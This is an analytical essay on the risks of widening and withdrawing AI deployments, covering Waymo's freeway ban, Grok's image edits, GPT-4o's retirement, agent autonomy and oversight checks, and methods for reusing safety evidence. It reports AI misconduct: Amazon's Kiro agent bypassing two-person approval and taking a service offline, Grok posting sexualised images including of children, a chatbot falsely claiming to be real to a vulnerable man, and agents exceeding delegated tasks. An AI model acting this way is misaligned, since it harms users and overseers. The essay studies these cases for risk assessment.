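Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways twice in 2026. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company paused freeway rides in May in connection with a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. In June, it told the federal regulator that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway rides later in the year.

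On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety".

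Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides on the same day in all five markets that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California's DMV had no power over Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but cars there could have had the same fault, so Waymo suspended rides by road type rather than by state.

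The withdrawal was also narrow. The company kept its city-street service and continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas in total, while Potter counts 15. By either count, most areas had never had freeway rides, so the pause did not reduce their service.

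Detection and withdrawal together took six days from the incident on Route 101. Waymo says the work-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so little physical harm seems to have persisted. That was partly luck, because a car that enters a closed lane may meet workers on foot. A handful of incursions without injuries or collisions is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Deciding when to resume was harder. The DMV referred to "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrective measures had not prevented, while Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Three cars in one closure were not three independent failures, because they probably misread the same cones. But the May incidents, the incursions in the June report and the recurrence in November support the DMV's description better than Waymo's.

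The fix was hard to test. Suppose, for illustration, that a car used to enter one in every 1,000 closures it met. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an incursion to be 95% confident that the new rate was lower. It could gather some of these in simulation or with specialists aboard, but it would have to include awkward closures, such as ones with missing cones. If Waymo returned the cars to service after a short test without incursions, there would be a good chance that the fault was still there.

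Waymo also points to 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. The freeway withdrawal might therefore increase injuries if former freeway passengers now drive themselves. But the average covers a great many ordinary miles, so it is weak evidence about safety in work zones. Passengers who stay with Waymo will spend more time on city streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists. A full estimate of the pause's effect on injuries would have to include both groups.

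The DMV will lift its restriction and let Waymo return to the freeways for a second time when the company shows that its corrective action is effective. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, it had given no timetable.

### Grok's image editing on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, people began asking it to alter photographs of women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis, and the account posted the results. Requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the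 nine days before, and conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

That is an average of 200,000 such images a day, so each day of delay was expensive. Detection was not the main obstacle, because the images were public and the women in them complained. The research group AI Forensics published its first report on 5 January. A day later, X's head of product announced record engagement on the platform, without mentioning the images. The limits came in this order:

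| Date in January 2026 | Limit | What it left available |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Only paying subscribers could get images by tagging Grok in a post | The same function for subscribers, and free editing by other routes |
| 14 | Grok's account on X could no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Some other kinds of sexualised image, and Grok's own app and website |
| Announced with the clothing limit | X blocked images of real people in such clothing in countries where they are illegal | Countries without such a law, and Grok's own app and website |

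Conger and colleagues date the subscriber limit to 8 January, while Nolan (2026) reports that Grok announced it on the 9th, so it probably took effect overnight. The limit reduced the number of images significantly, but paying users could still use the function, which was no safer than before. DW reports that xAI wanted to prevent anonymous abuse. A payment record may deter some people and help investigators, but it does not protect the person in the photograph.

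The limit also covered only one way of reaching the model. KEYT reports that an "edit image" button on X still worked for everyone, and that Grok's website and app still generated images for free. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that the website required no login, bank card or proof of age. It argues that safeguards must exist at every access point. The case supports this, because someone whose request failed on X could make the image on the website and post it on X.

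Limiting what Grok could do did more to address the harm than limiting access to subscribers, because it applied to everyone who used Grok's account. Afterwards, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users can evade a rule that names a garment more easily than one that requires the pictured person's consent, but software can't easily check consent.

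AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in about half of a sample of Grok's images on X from late December, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came before or just as the clothing limit took effect, so the limit probably explains little of it unless X had quietly introduced it earlier. Unannounced filters may have contributed, and subscribers may have asked for different images.

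Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the country limit separately. That would be hard, because X announced it together with the clothing limit while some governments were also acting. Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether on 10 January and Malaysia on the 11th. A country limit is also poorly suited to this harm, because somebody in a country without the limit can alter a photograph of a woman in a country with it, and her colleagues can see the result wherever they are. Waymo's cars, by contrast, can only endanger people on the roads where they drive.

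The app and website remained a problem. AI Forensics found that they could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a mid-January analysis in which the overwhelming majority of content people generated with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. Months later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem continued and that the images were hard for outsiders to count because Grok keeps them private by default. Restricting the public account therefore reduced the public spread of the images, but any abuse that moved to the app became harder to detect.

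None of the limits removed existing images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images in 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the 101 were still on X on 15 January. If the sample was representative, 29% of the estimated total would be over 6,000 images. Some images remained available through direct links after X had removed the posts. X could still delete those files, but not the copies people had saved.

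### GPT-4o and the people attached to it

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a system can itself hurt people. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o without notice from ChatGPT, where it had been available for about 15 months. Many users objected, some because they had built working habits around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. Some said it was like losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back, and it returned within days.

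Removing GPT-4o was technically easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the model and continued to offer it through the API. But restoring access could not undo the distress the removal had caused, and only paying users got the model back.

Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, that could be several hundred thousand people. By then OpenAI had added ways to adjust the tone of newer models, which may have suited people who liked GPT-4o's style but probably not those who thought of it as a particular companion.

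The percentage also understates the harm of withdrawing GPT-4o because it counts every user equally. Most people can switch models in a few minutes, but two weeks may be too short for somebody who confided in GPT-4o every night. Such people are probably over-represented among the last 0.1%, since users with weaker preferences had already switched.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have kept it. Plaintiffs in several of the lawsuits over psychological harm blame GPT-4o in particular, and some of the people who most wanted to keep it may have been at the greatest risk from it. Keeping it would have prolonged any such harm, but removing it suddenly could leave a vulnerable person without a familiar source of support.

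Reversing an expansion step is usually more disruptive the longer the step has been in force. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, before many people could have come to rely on it. A developer that has doubts about an older model could first close it to new users. This stops the number of people who depend on the model from growing and leaves time to help those who already do, but it is unsuitable if the model is doing serious harm every day.

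### Published weights, stored memories and API dependencies

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, even if it deletes its own copy and changes the licence, so the withdrawal time in the formula has no upper limit. The time to detect is also long, because people who run a model privately send no logs to its developer.

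Meta had this problem in 2023 even though it had not published the weights openly. In February, it began giving approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them and could share them again, so Meta could no longer limit access to the researchers it had approved.

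Releasing safer weights doesn't remove the old ones. People who want the old behaviour can keep using them, and with some further training they can weaken a model's refusals. The extra harm may shrink over time if better models become available to everyone, but the developer can't control this. Permanence can also benefit users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who depended on the model could have kept using it, but so could anyone who wanted to misuse it.

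A developer can withdraw stored memories more easily than weights, because it usually holds the only full copy of the memories. Suppose the payments company finds on 1 September that its assistant stored the false note about paperless statements on 1 June. Deleting the note stops it from affecting future replies, but the customer has already missed letters, and other files may contain text the assistant wrote from the note.

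If the company can't tell which notes are false, it could restore everybody's memory from a copy made before 1 June, but that would also erase three months of correct notes. If it had a record of where each note came from, it could delete only the notes from the faulty source and any later notes that drew on them. It would have to start keeping this record before the problem arose.

A developer can also shut off API access to an old model almost instantly, but the homework company that built its app on that model would then have nothing to offer its pupils. The company may have written its instructions and tests around the old model's behavior, so even a better replacement needs checking. If 500 companies each needed two weeks to test a replacement, the testing would take about 20 years of work in total. A long notice period makes the change easier to plan, but during that period the old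 model keeps running with whatever faults led the developer to retire it.

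## Which axes change risk most

The harm formula allows a comparison between axes, but which one changes risk most depends on how large a step the developer takes along each. The three changes that follow are invented, as is the deployment they start from, which causes 10 units of harm a week.

If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, harm rises to 20.

If traffic stays the same but 5% of users are now people for whom the system fails twice as often and each failure does ten times the harm, each of these users accounts for 20 times as much harm as an ordinary user. Total harm rises from 10 to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 × 20 = 19.5.

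If the users stay the same but the developer removes a check that stopped 90% of failures, harm rises from 10 units to 100, because the original 10 units came from the 10% of failures that the check missed.

Autonomy seems to matter far more than the other two axes, but almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the check stops 90% of failures. Removing a check that stops a share c of failures multiplies harm by 1/(1 − c), which is 10 when c is 90%. If c is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, harm rises by only about 16%. A check has to stop half of all failures before removing it increases harm as much as doubling the traffic does.

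Other studies found that human approvers catch a larger share of bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond their request. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game with over 40,000 plays. The players knew the game was testing them, so they were probably more alert than people at work.

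| Check the developer removes | Share of bad actions it stopped | Harm afterwards, from a base of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer | 90% | 100 |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 89% | 91 |
| Players of the browser game | About 67% | 30 |
| People supervising everyday tasks | About 60% | 25 |
| Paid testers approving coding commands | 13.6% | 11.6 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 10.5 |

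These rates come from different tasks, and some people in the everyday-task study may have approved an unrequested purchase because they liked the idea. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Clearer prompts might raise c, and removing approval would then increase risk more.

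Risk also depends on what replaces the check. If Anthropic's classifier replaced the paid testers, harm would fall from 10 to about 1.3, even though the agent had gained autonomy. But in the everyday-task study, an automated reviewer stopped about 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than people did. Developers therefore can't assume that software will be the better reviewer for their own products.

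The sizes of the steps are also arbitrary, since nobody can say how many doublings of traffic equal the removal of one approval requirement. Between March and November, the payments company's traffic rose a thousandfold. Opening the assistant to the public multiplied harm per conversation by 3.5, and letting it settle disputes alone multiplied that harm by nearly five. Traffic therefore contributed most to total harm but nothing to harm per conversation, which may be the fairer measure if each conversation also brings a benefit.

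### Worst outcomes and blind spots

Expected harm is only one way to rank the axes. The entries below are rough judgements about a typical step along each axis, and the last column summarizes the earlier comparison of what developers can withdraw and repair.

| Axis | What determines the rise in expected harm | Worst outcome the step can add | Developer's view of failures | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
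| Traffic volume | Growth in use | Many failures at once | Better for rare failures, worse if reviewers fall behind | Easy |
| User population | Share of vulnerable users and how badly failures hurt them | A user's death | Poor, because the harm happens elsewhere | Poor once someone is hurt or dependent |
| Geography | Failure rate in the new language or setting | Deaths on the road, for a vehicle | Poor where staff don't know the language | Easy, apart from injuries |
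| Feature set | Value of what the feature can reach | Theft of everything the system can read | Good for logged actions, poor for leaks | Easy for the tool, impossible for leaked data |
| Autonomy and permissions | Quality of the lost check, and the size of the permitted actions | The largest loss the permissions allow | Worse, as fewer people watch | Easy for the permission, often not for the action |
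| Integration channel | Quality of the partner's controls | Misuse that nobody can stop, if the weights are public | Worst of the six | From minutes to never |

A developer could reasonably rank volume first for expected harm and last for the other three criteria. The user population is harder to rank because its position depends on how bad one thinks the worst outcome is. If the vulnerable group is 0.15% of users, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, instead of 5%, the same invented multipliers raise harm only from 10 to about 10.3. But those multipliers treat a failure in this group as ten times as bad as an ordinary one, which is far too low for a death. If the system fails these users twice as often, each failure has to be about 334 times as bad as an ordinary one for total harm to double. Most people would consider a death much more than 334 times as bad as a wrong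 refund. This value judgement is easy to miss when harm is reported as a single number.

### Autonomy or access

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control. It describes five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code. It then examines how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. Some benefits grow, but so do the risks to safety, privacy and security. The paper singles out the highest level because developers at lower levels control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in a way that no developer foresaw.

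This argument relies on cases and concepts, without measured failure rates. It also doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from that of access, since an agent that can run any code it writes also has very wide access. Mitchell and colleagues name broader system access, alongside reduced oversight, as a threat to safety. They end with a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A tester looking at one line of code usually has no such independent evidence, so the example supports keeping good checks more than keeping every approval prompt.

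Incident records offer some support for the view that autonomy matters. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) coded 695 incidents from two public repositories. It counted autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the system's contributions and high if the system took the lead. In 60 incidents, 54 of them high-autonomy, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. This happened in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of low-autonomy ones. In the formula's terms, autonomy raised h(s) by removing the time to intervene.

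All 12 types of failure in Wang and colleagues' scheme occurred at both levels of autonomy. They conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form failures take but doesn't prevent them altogether.

A second collection shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public reports about AI agents and recorded whether anyone had suffered actual harm. Among the 336 reports in which a generative system itself acted, the share with actual harm rose steeply with autonomy. Their detailed counts, regrouped here, show why this is weak evidence:

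| Type of report | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Real-world attacks and safety failures | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

The overall share of reports with actual harm rises with autonomy mainly because vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm, make up 92% of the records about assistants but only 44% of those about fully autonomous agents. Within each type of report, the share does not rise steadily. Autonomous agents may cause more accidents, or researchers may have spent more time probing assistants. The registry data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the rise to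 autonomy.

The case for putting access first is that an agent can't directly damage what it can't reach. The main advantage of limiting access is that a developer can do it without knowing how often the system fails. Unlike human approval, it can also put a ceiling on losses. If software caps the payments assistant at 1,000 refunds a day of no more than €50 each, wrong refunds can't cost more than €50,000 a day, even if the model gets every one wrong and reviewers catch none of them.

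In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the two-person approval that production changes normally needed, and it took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Either narrower access or a second engineer who rejected the change would have prevented this. Cases like this can't show whether access or oversight matters more, because access sets the largest possible loss and oversight affects how often the agent causes it.

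The databases don't show which axes change risk most, either. The most common failure in Wang and colleagues' collection, with 261 cases, was a system going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. But this category includes an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, so the count is a poor measure of access. Kumar and colleagues' database has a field for tool access, but its value is unknown in all 487 records.

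### Vulnerable users and uncontrolled copies

Many of the most serious documented cases involve systems with little autonomy and few permissions. Wang and colleagues found 54 incidents in which people had come to depend on a system for emotional support, judgement or tasks they once did themselves, and 49 of them were low-autonomy. They include suicides after long conversations with companion chatbots. In another case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. An approval step for tool calls would not have helped, because the chatbot only wrote text.

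*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a child plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. This is a large body of evidence that having child users affects risk, but without matching adult cases it can't show that this affects risk more than autonomy or access does. Incident reports also rarely establish how far the AI system caused a death. Some deaths involve high autonomy. Wang and colleagues include a Tesla driver who was killed after using Autopilot for 37 minutes of his final trip, with his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He had used the system regularly for months, so his dependence on it had weakened the supervision that was supposed to make its autonomy safe.

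The argument that distribution is among the axes that change risk most rests on the publication of a model's weights. More completely than any other step, publication combines the creation of copies that the developer cannot monitor or recall with the transfer of control over the other axes to whoever holds a copy.

How much widening a deployment changes risk depends on what the model can do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Two of the five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. If current practices continued for five years, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm in that time, such as more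 than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

These are the kinds of harm for which an uncontrolled copy of a capable model would be most worrying. But Saeri and colleagues asked about types of risk, not about ways of widening a deployment, so their results support the distribution argument only indirectly. The percentages are also expert opinions from late 2025, not measured frequencies. A small model would add little to these dangers if people can already download stronger ones. Most new channels are also much easier to control than published weights.

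### What reporting bias does to the counts

Incident counts don't include the total number of sessions, so they can't give failure rates. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports (28%) about agents and users' files. This would be strong evidence against removing approval only if a much smaller share of all sessions ran without it. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If the same were true of the agents in the 290 reports, sessions without approval would be only slightly over-represented, as one would expect if approval were a weak check. The two samples cover different products and periods, so this comparison is only a hint.

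The chance that an incident becomes public also varies between axes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that two of the main databases take their cases from news articles, while outsiders can't analyse developers' internal records. Journalists are more likely to report a child's death than a company's lost files, and the company may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents destroy data at 1,000 companies and 1% of the cases become public, while 20 families lose someone after chatbot use and half speak publicly. A database would then contain ten cases of each kind.

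*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harm is so under-reported that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it counts some incidents twice. Lower bounds don't rank the axes, though, because much more harm may go unreported on some axes than on others.

Researchers can also miss incidents that are already public. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search left out and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 they analysed. Their high-autonomy cases also come mostly from later years, so differences between these and the other cases partly reflect newer products and changing news coverage.

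Recording incidents in more detail would help compare the axes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident on ten dimensions, including physical, financial and privacy harm, and records who was harmed. These ratings could help compare how severely different groups are harmed. To compare the axes, however, a database would also need to record the system's access, autonomy and channel, and how much it was used without incident.

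### One system at one starting point

Neither the arithmetic nor the incident records support a single ranking of these axes for all AI systems. For a companion chatbot with no tools, admitting teenagers may increase risk most. For a coding agent with access to a live database, the largest increase may come from removing a good reviewer, and for a robotaxi, from expanding to a city with snow. For a model that gives real help with biological weapons, publishing the weights could increase risk more than any of these changes.

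The order of the axes can also change for the same product. In March, the payments assistant had no tools, so requiring approval for its actions would have had no effect. By November it was issuing refunds, and removing a reviewer who caught 90% of the bad ones would have multiplied the harm from them by ten. If the reviewers were catching only 13.6%, doubling the traffic would have increased the harm more than removing them would have.

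The company can measure its catch rate by occasionally placing a fake bad refund in the reviewers' queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It would have to repeat the comparison after each widening, because each one changes the starting point for the next. In the invented example, doubling the traffic adds 10 units of harm with the good reviewer and 100 without.

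## How much old evidence counts when one axis changes

Measuring everything again after each widening would be safest, but it is slow and may be impossible for rare failures. Suppose the payments assistant has had 1,000 checked conversations in Ireland without a serious failure, and the company then opens in Poland. If the company reuses all the Irish evidence, the rule of three puts the Polish failure rate below 0.3%. If it discards that evidence, 100 Polish conversations without a serious failure would only put the rate below 3%. Neither approach seems right, because the Irish conversations provide a good deal of evidence about how the assistant handles refunds but very little about its Polish.

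Safety engineers and insurers have each developed a method for counting old evidence in part. The engineers' method gives a level of confidence that the new failure rate is below some limit, while the insurers' gives a best estimate of the rate itself.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. When a test has no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is often little more than a convenient guess. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then reports the lowest confidence allowed by any prior compatible with those beliefs.

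Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that has operated through autumn and winter and will continue in the same city in spring and summer. They count driving in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The assessor holds three beliefs:

- with confidence 0.8, the old failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios
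- with confidence 0.8, the new failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
- with confidence 0.9, the new rate is no worse than the old one

The third belief links the two seasons, so clean driving in winter can support a claim about summer. The 0.9 is based on the share of driving that involves difficult scenarios, which is 9% in summer and 14% in winter. No formula turns those percentages into 0.9, so the assessor has to use judgment.

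Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight to one, when the goal is to show that a car's summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The benefit of more winter driving levels off. The method also assumes that the car's software and hardware don't change, so it does not cover an update released between the seasons.

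One prior that meets all three conditions shows why the benefit levels off. In the table, "unsafe" means a failure rate just over 1 in 1,000.

| Possibility | Old rate | New rate | Belief at the start | Belief after 1,000 clean old and 200 clean new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 80.7% |
| Only the new context safe | Unsafe | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 4.7% |
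| Neither safe | Unsafe | Equally unsafe | 10% | 3.9% |
| Only the old context safe | Zero | Unsafe | 10% | 10.6% |

Clean winter driving is strong evidence against the two possibilities in which the car is unsafe in winter. Only summer driving can count against the last row, where the car never fails in winter but fails too often in summer.

The same prior also casts doubt on the published numbers. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, it gives a confidence of 0.827 that summer is safe, but the paper reports a minimum of 0.844. With 1,000 winter scenarios added, the prior gives 0.854 and the paper about 0.899. A minimum over all compatible priors can't be higher than the result for any one of them, so the method as printed supports less confidence than the paper reports. The paper omits its proof, so the source of the gap is hard to find. The exchange rate of 1,000 for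 120 is best treated as an illustration.

Past a certain point, more old evidence lowers confidence. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence under this prior is 75.5%, down from 80% with no evidence. A record that good fits a winter rate of zero better than a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it favours the last row of the table. The drop comes from guarding against the least favourable prior, not from good winter driving making summer more dangerous. An assessor who could rule out a winter rate of zero would see a smaller drop.

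Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, had already described this effect, which they called "too good to be true". Their example concerns a car that moves from city A to city B. The company wants 95% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents is no higher than that of human drivers, and it starts out 90% confident that its car is a hundred times safer in city A. Given that belief, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for city A. The number of further miles the car must drive in city B depends on how sure the company is that B is no worse:

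| Confidence that city B is no worse | Fatality-free miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A single percentage point of doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the test. The old evidence is still worth keeping at 80%, even though city B then needs more miles than city A did. City A needed only 69 million miles because the company had a strong prior belief about that city, and it has no such belief about city B except through the comparison. A classical test with no prior belief would take 275 million miles, although classical confidence doesn't mean quite the same thing as confidence that starts from a prior belief.

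The 2020 model also gives zero confidence in B's safety if the company's confidence that B is no worse is 10% or less, however many miles the car has driven in either city. This matters because developers usually widen from easy conditions to harder ones. A company going from summer to winter, for example, could not honestly claim that winter was probably no worse.

### Credibility weighting

An insurer that covers driverless cars in several cities needs a crash rate for each. A city's own record is the most relevant evidence, but it may be thin. *Credibility weighting* blends it with the average for all cities:

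**estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the overall rate, where Z = w/(w + K)**

Here w is the city's exposure, such as miles driven. K is the random variation within cities divided by the real variation between them, so it is small when cities differ a lot and large when rates fluctuate a lot within each city. The larger K is, the longer the estimate stays near the average before the city's own record dominates.

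*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million driverless miles between June 2025 and April 2026.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
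| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record would get half the weight. Austin has the highest crash rate, but its estimate is close to those for San Francisco and Los Angeles because its own record gets so little weight.

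The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they would include a human driver running into a stationary Waymo car. An earlier study of insurance claims, which Jang cites, found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate here. An insurer could use the same method but would need to apply it to claims instead of crashes.

The city rates are also less exact than they look. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a research institute funded by American insurers, notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn more generally that regulators collect such reports to monitor systems, not to compare them. Jang estimated the miles in the period from Waymo's published totals and divided them among the cities by their shares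 of all miles up to December 2025. A newer, growing service such as Austin's would have a larger share of recent miles than of that total, so this method would make Austin's rate look too high and Phoenix's too low, which is the pattern in the table.

Some of Austin's difference may be real. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in IIHS's study, covering 2021 to 2024, Austin was the only one of the same four cities where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

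The weights depend on how one measures the variation within a city. Jang estimated it from differences between software versions and quarters. Jang also derives a second formula, which assumes that crashes vary only by chance around a steady rate. With the paper's fitted value for the variation between cities, that formula gives weights between 0.91 and 0.97, which would make Phoenix's estimate about 3.0 instead of 4.37. The right choice depends on how much of the variation within a city is noise, and the data are too coarse to determine that.

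### Forecasts for cities without a record

Jang also forecast crash rates for Miami, Boston and Denver, treating each as a city where Waymo had no record. Jang used a neural network to compare small areas of the map by their roads, land use, pedestrians and past crashes by human drivers, then calculated how similar each pair of cities was. The forecast for each new city relies most on the cities most similar to it. Boston's closest match was San Francisco, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical.

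| City | Closest match | Forecast median, crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Median with the main software version's effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

The intervals are very wide. The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end, which makes it almost useless to an insurer setting a price.

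The problem with the medians is that all three are far below the lowest rate in any city with a record, Phoenix's 2.90. Nothing about Boston's streets explains why Waymo should crash there a sixth as often as in San Francisco. The cause appears to be that the forecasting formula in the paper's Appendix C leaves out the effect of the software version. Jang's fitted model includes that effect, adding it on a logarithmic scale to a baseline and the effects of the city and of road and weather conditions. The fitted baseline is only about one crash per million miles, and the version in general use adds 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6. Restoring that effect brings all three medians within the observed range, as the last column shows.

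The omission could mislead an insurer. Jang treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as a bad result, which would raise Denver's median from 0.98 to 1.76. But at Waymo's overall rate, a million miles would bring five or six crashes, so three would be a fairly good result.

The version effect can't be read as a difference in safety. About 99% of the crashes carry the same version label, and mileage is available only by city, so a version with few crashes may have driven few miles. Taken at face value, the fitted effects would mean that the main version crashes about 14 times as often as the one before it, which is hard to believe. The lack of mileage by version could also make crash rates appear to jump between versions within a city, which may be one reason the weights in the first table are so low.

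Jang tested the similarity measure by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming one rate for every city gave a total score of −133 (closer to zero is better), while letting cities vary around a common average gave −28. Adding the similarity scores did not improve on that, at −30. Jang's simulations suggest that reliably detecting any benefit would take about twelve cities. Waymo's safety data through June 2026 covered five metropolitan areas. For now, an insurer entering a sixth would probably do as well using the overall average with a wide margin as using the similarity scores.

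### What "no worse" could mean for a chatbot or an agent

Both methods need a way to compare contexts. For a car, an assessor can count wet roads, dark hours and busy junctions. The payments company could count disputes over a charge, which made up 5% of the volunteers' conversations and 20% of the public's. By that measure the public is a harder context, so the company could not claim that opening to everyone was "no worse".

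A narrower claim might be defensible. The company could measure the mix of requests in Poland directly and apply "no worse" only to the failure rate within each type of request. It would claim, for example, that the assistant handles a Polish card dispute no worse than an Irish one. Testers could check this for common disputes and rely on the Irish record, with less than full confidence, for rare ones.

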